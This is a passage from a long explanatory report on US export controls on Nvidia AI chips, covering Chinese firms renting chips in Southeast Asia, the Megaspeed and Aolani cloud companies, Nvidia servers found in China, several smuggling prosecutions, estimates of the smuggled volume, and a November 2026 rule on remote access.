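Chips inside China are much harder to control. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military and is on a US blacklist, bought two H200 chips in October 2026 for about $123,000. The university can use them for any purpose until they wear out. INF has access to more than a thousand times as many chips, but only as long as Indosat provides it.

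It is unclear whether Indosat would ever cut INF off. In 2025 no US rule required it to drop a customer for being Chinese, and it had bought the racks with INF in mind. Ending the five-year contract early would lose it money and might lead to a lawsuit. But Indosat says regional and global customers are very interested in its AI cloud, and Zankore says demand already exceeds its planned capacity. Indosat could probably find another tenant within months, so a threat to disconnect INF is more credible than it would be in a weak market.

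Disconnection would also come too late for any model that INF had already finished, because a trained model is a set of files that the customer can copy home. Fortune (2025) recounted an earlier Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the matter. Nobody has reported that INF carried files this way, and it could send them over an ordinary internet connection. Cutting off a customer therefore limits only what it can do next. It would work best if the customer's plans became known early, but Indosat has little way of learning them.

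Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology. His argument applies at least as well to rentals. INF's engineers are presumably writing software for Nvidia's chips, and INF is paying an Indonesian company that buys from Nvidia. But without this deal, INF might have rented from someone else or trained smaller models instead of using Chinese chips.

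Renting has not made the controls pointless for China's AI industry as a whole. ByteDance also rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia, yet Chinese executives say the restrictions are stifling AI development in their country, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). The executives have an interest in saying so because they want the chips, but their complaint is plausible, because a Chinese company that rents must find an operator abroad with spare capacity, commit to it for years and accept that Washington may change the rules.

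For INF, the controls mostly determined where the chips were located and who collected the rent, but they did not stop the Shanghai company from using 2,304 Blackwell chips. Allowing the rental would be easier to defend if someone independent of INF could check how the chips were used, or if Indosat had at least agreed in advance on when it would cut off INF's access. Neither Indosat nor INF has described any such arrangement.

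## Megaspeed and Aolani, cloud companies serving Chinese customers

INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta are a small order for this trade. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips in under three years and rented computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group. Aolani, also founded in Singapore, planned to install about 36,000 chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Megaspeed and Aolani both bought servers from Aivres.

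Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States, but no such investigation of Aolani is publicly known. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's hardware was later sent to China, which would have been illegal without a license.

### A new name for a Singapore branch

Megaspeed began as the overseas operation of 7Road, a Chinese company that makes games and sells cloud computing. 7Road split the business off in 2023 and renamed it, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments.

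Many reports call Alice Huang the founder of Megaspeed. She came from a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. Megaspeed's corporate paperwork listed her as managing director for only the first eight months, but American agents who visited the company in June 2025 interviewed her as its chief executive, so the paperwork did not reliably show who ran it. Megaspeed says she left that August.

Under the headquarters test, Megaspeed would have needed a license for the advanced chips it bought if it had still been a 7Road subsidiary. After the split, it was an independent company based in Singapore and did not need one. Nvidia gave it a "stamp of approval" within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), compared with ten weeks for RiCloud AI. Megaspeed went on to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast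 Asia.

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024, and large shipments began that summer. Speedmatrix received about $1 billion worth of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another billion over the next nine, most of it from Aivres. The Times could not establish where such a new company got the money.

### Why the totals differ

In October 2025, the Times reported purchases of nearly $2 billion. Two months later, Bloomberg reported at least $4.6 billion. The two used different databases and counted over different periods.

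| Total | Reported by | Period | Customs records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | New York Times | About a year from mid-2024 | Malaysia, through ImportGenius |
| At least $4.6 billion | Bloomberg | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysia and Indonesia, through Big Trade Data |

C4ADS (2026) also gives $4.6 billion but attributes the figure to press reports, so it is not a third independent count. It dates the imports from 2022, while the Thai newspaper Thairath, citing Bloomberg, dates them from the company's founding in 2023. The later date is more likely, since Megaspeed didn't exist under that name in 2022.

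Bloomberg's total covers about 136,000 chips, an average of roughly $34,000 each. More than half were Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began shipping in large numbers only around the start of 2025. Much of the hardware therefore probably arrived that year.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains, so a no-sell list works only if those companies follow it too. Blackwell servers may have kept arriving through the autumn, but the published totals aren't broken down by month, so they don't show whether any arrived after June.

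### What Alibaba and ByteDance rented

Megaspeed leases Nvidia computing power to Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's findings. It isn't clear what share of the 136,000 chips Alibaba used, or what for.

Investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to the technology site The Decoder. Aolani says it has been an Nvidia cloud partner since 2023, so it too must have won Nvidia's approval within months. It has leased servers with H100 chips, the generation before Blackwell, to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025.

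In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a much bigger plan, in which Aolani would buy about 500 Blackwell systems from Aivres and install them in Malaysia for ByteDance. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, but an Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was then operating with about $100 million worth of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. At 72 chips per rack, 500 racks would hold 36,000 chips. Each rack would cost about $5 million, compared with the $3.1 million that Indosat paid, so the estimate may include networking and storage equipment.

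The Tom's Hardware article *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani would own and run the cluster, but that it was unclear who was paying for it. Nvidia told reporters that ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if the companies building it complied with export controls. ByteDance wanted the machines to do AI research outside China and serve its customers around the world. This is plausible because ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. The company was also considering more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia.

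In September 2026, Aolani (2026) partly answered the funding question by announcing a deal with Nvidia for 22,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia and the Philippines, with a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". It seems that Nvidia will help Aolani borrow and will take part of the rental income. If so, Nvidia can learn who the tenants are more easily than an ordinary supplier could, but it also has less reason to turn a large one away.

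The new chips would bring Aolani's total to just over 48,000, including about 26,000 from earlier projects. That is fewer than the 36,000 planned for ByteDance alone, so Aolani had evidently delayed or reduced that cluster, or left part of it out of the count.

In October it nevertheless signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia from the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). That would be enough for roughly 240,000 chips, based on the ratio of chips to power in Aolani's September announcement. Like Agencia's first letters, these may come to nothing.

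### When renting becomes something else

People often confuse the two allegations against Megaspeed. A photo caption in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the company as "suspected of selling remote access" to Chinese companies, as if that were the offense. But Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba have been public since 2025, and the rules generally allowed them until November 2026.

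The second allegation is that the hardware was moved into China, which would be illegal no matter who owned it. US officials were already looking into this allegation in October 2025, according to two people who spoke to the Times.

There is also a possible violation between the two. The Times noted that an arrangement like Megaspeed's could be unlawful if the cloud company was acting for a Chinese company. If Alibaba or 7Road actually bought the servers and Megaspeed only signed for them, the Chinese company would be the true recipient. If people in China ran Megaspeed, prosecutors could argue that it was headquartered in China and that the servers therefore needed a license to be shipped to Malaysia, even if they stayed there. The Times found that Megaspeed's director at the time was a Singaporean living in Shanghai, which would be relevant to that argument but far from enough to prove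 it.

Megaspeed and Aolani both started in 2023, won Nvidia's approval quickly, bought from Aivres with money from unclear sources, and rented to a large Chinese company. These facts are consistent with either a lawful cloud business or a smuggling operation. Megaspeed draws more suspicion mainly because reporters couldn't account for some of its hardware.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports were much larger than its declared data center capacity. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it could have innocent explanations. New servers can wait in warehouses for months until a building has enough power, and a cloud company can install machines in other companies' data centers. Megaspeed could also have sold some of the servers to another company in Malaysia. To show diversion, investigators would need to find the missing machines somewhere export controls prohibit them.

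### The machines in Shanghai, Inner Mongolia and Anhui

In late 2026, three news organizations found servers at Chinese companies or sites with links to Alice Huang. Chinese companies often pledge equipment as security for loans, and their lenders register it with the authorities. Reporters used these filings to find the machines.

| Report | Equipment | How reporters identified it | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
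| Reuters, November 2026 | Servers and modules worth up to $270 million | Descriptions and values, without naming restricted chips | Much of it at a Shanghai data center |
| Bloomberg, November 27 | One GB300 rack, a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | A serial number for the rack, the borrower's description for the rest | The same Shanghai data center |
| New York Times, December 2 | Nearly 400 servers, 28 of them with Blackwell chips | Serial numbers checked on the makers' websites | Shanghai, Inner Mongolia and Anhui |

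Adding the three totals together would probably count some machines twice. The Times and Reuters both used records from China's central bank, and a company called Wuhu Century Longteng appears in both stories.

Reuters reported the largest total but had the weakest evidence about the chips. According to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), the documents do not show whether the servers contained restricted chips or how they entered China. One entry suggests that some did contain restricted chips. It lists 128 servers with eight processors each and a combined computing power of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is about 0.97 petaflops per chip, close to the speed Nvidia advertises for the H100 and far above the weakened H20's. But the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until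 October 2023, was just as fast by this measure. If the servers contained H800s, they could have arrived legally before that date, even though the leases date from 2024.

Bloomberg's best evidence is a single GB300 NVL72 rack that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged to a Shanghai bank as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte would not say who first bought it.

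Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, once said that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) notes that a Blackwell rack is two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The $14 million loan is also oddly large, at more than four times what Indosat paid for each of its GB200 racks. Either Shuoyao pledged other assets too, or restricted racks are worth far more in Shanghai than in Jakarta.

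The second borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent company in Tokyo. It described its GB200 server and 32 H200 servers in documents for a loan in late 2025. Without serial numbers, the evidence that Kezhan has these servers depends on its own description being accurate, though a borrower takes a serious risk by lying to a lender about collateral.

The Times had the broadest evidence. Its reporters went through hundreds of pages of filings that did not mention Nvidia and identified the processors from serial numbers, according to The Straits Times. Most of the servers contained H100 or H200 chips, and these went to Wuhu Century Longteng, in Anhui, and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng.

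Somebody almost certainly broke the law to get much of this equipment into China. The United States does not authorize exports of Blackwell or H100 chips there. H200 sales became possible only after President Trump's December 2025 decision, and many of the filings predate it. But loan documents don't include shipping histories, so none of the three reports could establish who exported the machines, when, or through which country.

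Even the largest of these finds, 400 servers, would hold only about 3,200 chips at eight per server. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of at least 290,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The loan records would miss any server that its owner bought outright.

### How close the links to Alice Huang are

Most of the reported links are through her relatives. Reuters names Kang Wei as her husband, though the Times says only that he appears to be. Kang chaired Wuhu Century Longteng until 2024, and her sister, Huang Yu, controlled it through investment companies until early 2026.

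The Shanghai site, called the Yangtze River Delta Project, is connected to Megaspeed less directly, through its developer, the gaming company Century Huatong. Century Huatong has a stake in 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, and owns 70 percent of a company where Alice Huang was once a director. Century Litong, which leased up to 512 of the servers in the Reuters records, is a "preferred" Nvidia cloud partner, the same rank as RiCloud AI.

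Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", but it hasn't said whether that cooperation involved hardware. None of the reports shows that Alice Huang arranged a purchase. Reporters couldn't reach her, and her whereabouts are unknown.

Neither Bloomberg nor the Times traced the machines to Megaspeed or Aivres. Aivres is a less likely source because it builds its own servers, while Gigabyte and Super Micro, a Silicon Valley company, built the ones the Times found. Megaspeed remains a possible source. It bought most of its hardware from Aivres, but it spent several billion dollars in total, so the rest could easily have included 400 servers from other suppliers.

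The manufacturers could settle this fairly easily by looking up who first bought each serial number. Gigabyte asked the Times for its records and said it was looking into the matter. Super Micro said it did no business with the companies linked to Alice Huang and her family, though a middleman could have bought the servers and resold them.

Like Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company Aperia has been named in connection with servers in Shanghai. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), Aperia, also an Nvidia partner, bought Dell servers with H800 chips that later appeared in Chinese filings. Bloomberg, which found the link, did not report how the Shanghai company acquired the servers or whether Alice Huang was involved.

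### A criminal investigation and a late listing

The US government was already investigating Megaspeed when the Times wrote about the company in October 2025. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police have also been investigating Megaspeed under local law.

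Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in 2025 that it was "operating fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including US export controls. In 2026 it began an internal investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, 2026, and the joint statement on November 16 referred to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

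BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, about 17 months after the inspection. The Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often make such requests because a public listing can alert suspects or reveal evidence. But Megaspeed's chief executive had already spoken to federal agents, so little secrecy was left to protect. Senator Maria Cantwell challenged Commerce's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the list a week later. The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than new evidence, although the Justice Department may have withdrawn its request.

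The listing covers seven companies, including Speedmatrix, which received the Malaysian shipments, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary. BIS cited only a risk of diversion. According to Bot Mutiny, BIS also recorded "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, which fits the Times's account of Megaspeed's origins.

Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, before the listing. The listing restricts other suppliers, but Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has.

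### The spying allegation and the crisis at Nvidia

In October 2026 the Times reported that US officials had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset who sent information to Beijing. Officials had put her under surveillance and learned that she was close to Jensen Huang, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026). The Times later reported that her information went to China's Ministry of State Security.

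The spying allegation depends on intelligence that outsiders can't assess, since closeness to a chief executive is not evidence of spying. The joint statement by Commerce and Justice, the fullest official account of the case, describes possible export violations but does not mention espionage. China's foreign ministry called the spying claims groundless on November 9, and Jensen Huang has told Congress that he never gave her secrets. Even if true, the allegation wouldn't show that Megaspeed moved chips into China.

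According to a chronology in *美商务部与司法部：英伟达曾将Megaspeed列入禁售名单* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. He returned 11 days later after President Trump intervened, arguing that Nvidia's founder was vital to the US economy. The episode bears on chip sales because Jensen Huang had personally urged Trump to allow the H200 into China, and because Trump reportedly knew of the intelligence about Alice Huang but did not act on it for fear of disrupting Nvidia's sales. Jensen Huang told Congress in his opening statement on December 1 that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. He still opposed a ban on advanced chip sales there, but said that "national security must set the boundaries".

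### Nvidia's defense of its checks

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo defended Megaspeed in October 2025. He said Nvidia's compliance team had found that a company headquartered outside China owned all of Megaspeed, "with no China shareholders". He also said that Nvidia staff had visited the sites several times, most recently that week, and found no evidence of diversion. He said Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud", which US rules allowed.

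By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sell list for four months, but anyone who read Rizzo's statement would have thought Nvidia had no concerns about the company. The two are compatible, since Nvidia could have stopped selling to Megaspeed as a precaution while still believing it innocent. "Small" is also a strange description of a business that had bought $2 billion worth of equipment, even if that was less than 2 percent of the roughly $115 billion Nvidia's data center division sold in a year.

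C4ADS later reported that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. This doesn't directly contradict Rizzo, since a shareholder can have ties to China without being Chinese. The headquarters test doesn't cover such ties either, so Nvidia may have applied it correctly and still learned little about whom it was dealing with. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden White House, told the Times that Megaspeed had raised "many red flags" and that he could hardly see a justification for the risk. Nvidia officials said they had seen no red flags.

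The site visits are better evidence against the diversion allegation, but their value depends on what the staff checked. The 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers across two countries. A visitor could see a data center full of Nvidia servers and not notice that a few hundred were missing. To detect that, Nvidia would have to compare the serial numbers on site with those of every server Megaspeed had bought, including the ones that came through Aivres. Rizzo didn't say whether anyone had done this.

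On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and begin requiring overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are. If Megaspeed's servers had run such software from the start, Nvidia could have noticed within days if a large group of them went offline or reappeared in Shanghai. The software would not have shown how many of the other servers Alibaba was using.

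## Smuggling cases that ran through US companies

Of the companies in the CBS story, Topmost has the closest reported link to a criminal case. CBS connected it to a California businessman whom a grand jury had recently indicted on charges of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. US prosecutors have described several such schemes since 2025. In most, a small US company bought chips domestically and then sent them abroad with false paperwork. The domestic purchase could look much like one by RiCloud AI or Aivres.

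### Topmost, 2CRSi and the subpoenas

Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorized reseller for 2CRSi, an Nvidia partner that builds servers. In October 2026, according to Deutscher, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client that "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". A company that receives a subpoena may be only a witness. If 2CRSi's account is right, it noticed a red flag and reported it, as BIS wants sellers to do. But this is 2CRSi's own account, and a company that has to tell investors about a subpoena has an incentive to say it reported the client.

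Deutscher doesn't say whether that client was Topmost or name the indicted businessman. Greg Lui, whom federal agents arrested on October 1, 2026, fits the description. But the company in his case is EarthMade Computer, in City of Industry near Los Angeles, and Kovar (2026) doesn't mention Topmost in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Even a confirmed link to an indicted man would be weak evidence about what Topmost did.

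Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui used EarthMade to buy restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and had them re-exported to China without licenses. The documents allegedly named permissible users and destinations. In one order, 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. The indictment also says that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months, which is odd because shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they move.

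The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The buyer in Kovar's example is only "China-based", which could mean a private company. Lui has been indicted on three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. He is presumed innocent.

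Nvidia has received subpoenas too. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters on December 1 that prosecutors were treating the company as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) connects the subpoenas to Megaspeed. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, citing Bloomberg, adds that prosecutors wanted information about servers made by Super Micro, the subject of the largest prosecution so far.

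### ALX Solutions: an exporter in El Monte

In August 2025, federal authorities arrested two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* alleges that they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips between October 2022 and July 2025. Neither the defendants nor their company had applied for a license. According to Freifeld, ALX was founded in 2022, shortly after the United States introduced its broad chip controls.

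*2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China* reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Super Micro in about a year and told the seller that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. More than 20 of ALX's shipments went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The freight companies never paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China sent it money, including $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors also say ALX falsely labeled a shipment in December 2024.

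None of this proves that a particular chip reached China, since a Chinese company can pay for equipment it means to use in Singapore. The stronger evidence is probably on the defendants' phones, where investigators say they found messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia. The case rested on a criminal complaint, which comes before an indictment, when the Justice Department announced it, and neither defendant had entered a plea.

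### Janford Realtor: a front company in Florida

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate transaction, as a front for buying Nvidia chips and exporting them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment alleges two completed exports totaling 400 A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Law enforcement stopped two more attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s.

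In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four people, two US citizens and two Chinese nationals. Prosecutors say the group knew it needed licenses, never applied for any, and lied about where the chips were going. It allegedly received $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme.

Brian Raymond, one of the four, ran an electronics company in Alabama and allegedly supplied Nvidia chips to the others. A sale from Alabama to Florida needs no export license, but prosecutors charged him with export violations and smuggling because they say he supplied the chips for illegal export as part of the conspiracy. His case depends on what he knew, and a seller who was honest but careless about its customers could deny knowing that the chips would be exported illegally.

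### Hao Global: a guilty plea in Texas

Hao Global, near Houston, is the clearest of the four cases because its owner admitted the crime. Alan Hao Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would get them.

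The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025), a South Texas public broadcaster. More than $50 million came from China to fund the purchases. Ganjei also said Hsu's conviction was the first in a case about diverting AI technology. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court had scheduled sentencing for February 18, 2026.

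The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other men. One of them, Benlin Yuan, headed the US subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, which makes him the closest parallel in these cases to the executives of RiCloud AI or Aivres. Prosecutors accuse him of helping a Hong Kong logistics company arrange inspections of mislabeled chips, and of discussing false information to give US authorities after they had detained a shipment. He is charged with conspiracy, which does not depend on whether his employer is Chinese-owned.

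### Super Micro: $2.5 billion in purchases

In the Super Micro case, by contrast, the US company was the seller and the buyer was in Southeast Asia. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allege that the three had the Southeast Asian company order servers in its own name, then helped send them on to China without a license.

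The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says that the Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of technology from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If the allegations are true, the total that reached China is between those figures, but the announcement doesn't give it. News stories often say that the defendants conspired to divert $2.5 billion worth, though the announcement uses that figure only for the company's purchases.

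According to the indictment, the defendants and executives at the Southeast Asian company prepared false records showing that the company was the end user and would keep the servers, partly to get the orders past Super Micro's own compliance staff. They also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to find. This should lower confidence in site visits, including those Nvidia cited when it defended Megaspeed, because a visitor who counts the machines without checking that they run may be counting replicas.

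The three defendants are at different stages:

- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the broker, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. His sentencing is set for September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.
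- Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, because Super Micro had received a subpoena that might matter to his defense.
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court.

Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Constantin, the company said in August that it was cooperating with the investigation and that nobody in its current top management had known what was going on. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that nothing happened, but prosecutors will still have to prove at trial what Liaw knew.

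### What makes it a crime

In all four cases, prosecutors allege an export to China without the required license and false statements that hid it. They do not need to show that the US company had a Chinese owner. The table compares the four cases with the two companies in the CBS story.

| US company | Owner | Alleged offense | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | "Their" company, run by two Chinese nationals living in California | Unlicensed exports, false label | Charged by complaint, August 2025 |
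| Janford Realtor | A US citizen and a Chinese national | Unlicensed exports, false destinations | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Hao Global | A US citizen | Unlicensed exports, false shipping papers | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Super Micro | Public shareholders | Unlicensed exports and a false end user, allegedly arranged by insiders and a broker | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive; company not charged |
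| RiCloud AI | Yuxing InfoTech, Shenzhen | None alleged | Not charged |
| Aivres | Reportedly Inspur Electronic, which is on the Entity List | None alleged | Not charged; officials are looking into its business |

Hsu, who pleaded guilty to smuggling, is an American citizen, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), so his company would have passed any test based on the owner's nationality. Super Micro is a public American company with its own compliance department. A ban on selling chips to Chinese-owned companies in California would not have stopped either scheme. It might have stopped ALX, depending on how it treated Chinese citizens living in the United States.

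Chinese ownership alone isn't enough for a conviction. RiCloud AI would break the law if it shipped a Blackwell server to Shenzhen without a license, and so would an American-owned company. Ownership can affect whether a shipment needs a license, as it does under the headquarters test for Chinese companies' units abroad, but the violation is still the unlicensed shipment.

For a criminal conviction under the export control law, prosecutors also have to show intent. In the complaint against ALX's owners, they accuse them of exporting chips "knowingly and willfully". The need to show intent is one reason the announcements focus on false papers, since people who believe a shipment is legal have little reason to lie about its destination. An honest mistake can still lead to a civil penalty but is unlikely to lead to prison.

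Lying to a seller during a domestic sale can be part of a smuggling crime. In Operation Gatekeeper, a complaint against the owner of a New York technology company alleges that intermediaries bought Nvidia chips by falsely saying they were for customers in the United States or in countries that don't require a license. In such a case, the sellers could have delivered the chips lawfully without knowing the buyers' real plan. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another group that allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.

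The lawful and criminal cases are hardest to tell apart by the buyers' businesses and finances. Janford had the name of a property company but bought AI chips, and Agencia is a whisky importer that agreed to lease them. Hao Global had almost no money, and neither Agencia nor RiCloud AI's parent could easily pay for 300 servers. These are good reasons for Nvidia to ask who is paying and where the machines will go. But Janford allegedly lied about its exports, while Agencia announced its data center plans to its shareholders, and no prosecutor has accused Agencia or RiCloud AI of making false statements.

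### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

Court cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Lui's order of 27 servers works out to about $281,000 per server, and RiCloud AI's lease to $400,000. Prosecutors' figures for the exports by Lui, Hao Global and the Super Micro defendants total $970 million, counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers. At those server prices, with eight chips per server, that total would correspond to between 19,000 and 28,000 chips, though some of Hao Global's share never left the country. ALX and Janford add only hundreds more.

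In a September 2026 report, C4ADS looked for the chips at the receiving end and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips over about six months, at roughly $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials for this kind of business. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry, so their identities matter more than the number of chips.

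The figure of 56 greatly understates the scale of the trade. Janford alone allegedly sent seven times as many to China, and its part in the trade was small. Private companies, unlike public universities, don't have to publish their purchases, and a university that knows a chip is restricted may leave it out of the notice. C4ADS calls its own figures an undercount, and the $13.4 million in shipments it found in trade records is less than a twentieth of what prosecutors attribute to Lui.

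Epoch AI's estimate is far larger, at least 290,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The unit measures computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100, and the number of physical chips could be lower than 290,000. Nobody could count that many smuggled chips individually, so the figure has to be an inference from incomplete evidence and deserves less confidence than a count of serial numbers. It is still the better guide to scale, because smugglers try to stay out of the records that C4ADS and prosecutors use.

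If Epoch AI is right, the prosecutions cover less than a tenth of the smuggled chips, ignoring differences in their power. The share could be much higher if most of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, since that amount would have bought between 50,000 and 71,000 chips at the same prices. The Super Micro trial may reveal how many of the servers went there.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad should be counted separately. Epoch AI's figure is for hardware brought into China, and C4ADS's shipments also crossed the border. The 56 chips appear in contracts to buy equipment, which suggests they were in China too. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta and the chips Alibaba rented from Megaspeed therefore don't belong in these totals, unless someone later moved them to China. Adding rented chips would better show how much computing power Chinese companies have, but the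 total would no longer be an estimate of smuggling.

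## The November 2026 rule on remote access, and what it leaves open

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule that took effect on November 19, six days before CBS published its story. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips abroad now needs a license if they know the chips will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. Most shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, whoever the users are. The rule would have applied to much of what Aivres sold to Southeast Asia, but it does not apply to chips that stay in California.

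### How much computing power is too much

The rule covers the AI chips that BIS already controlled and the computers that contain them. The restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In effect, BIS now applies the headquarters test to companies that log in to the chips as well as those that receive them.

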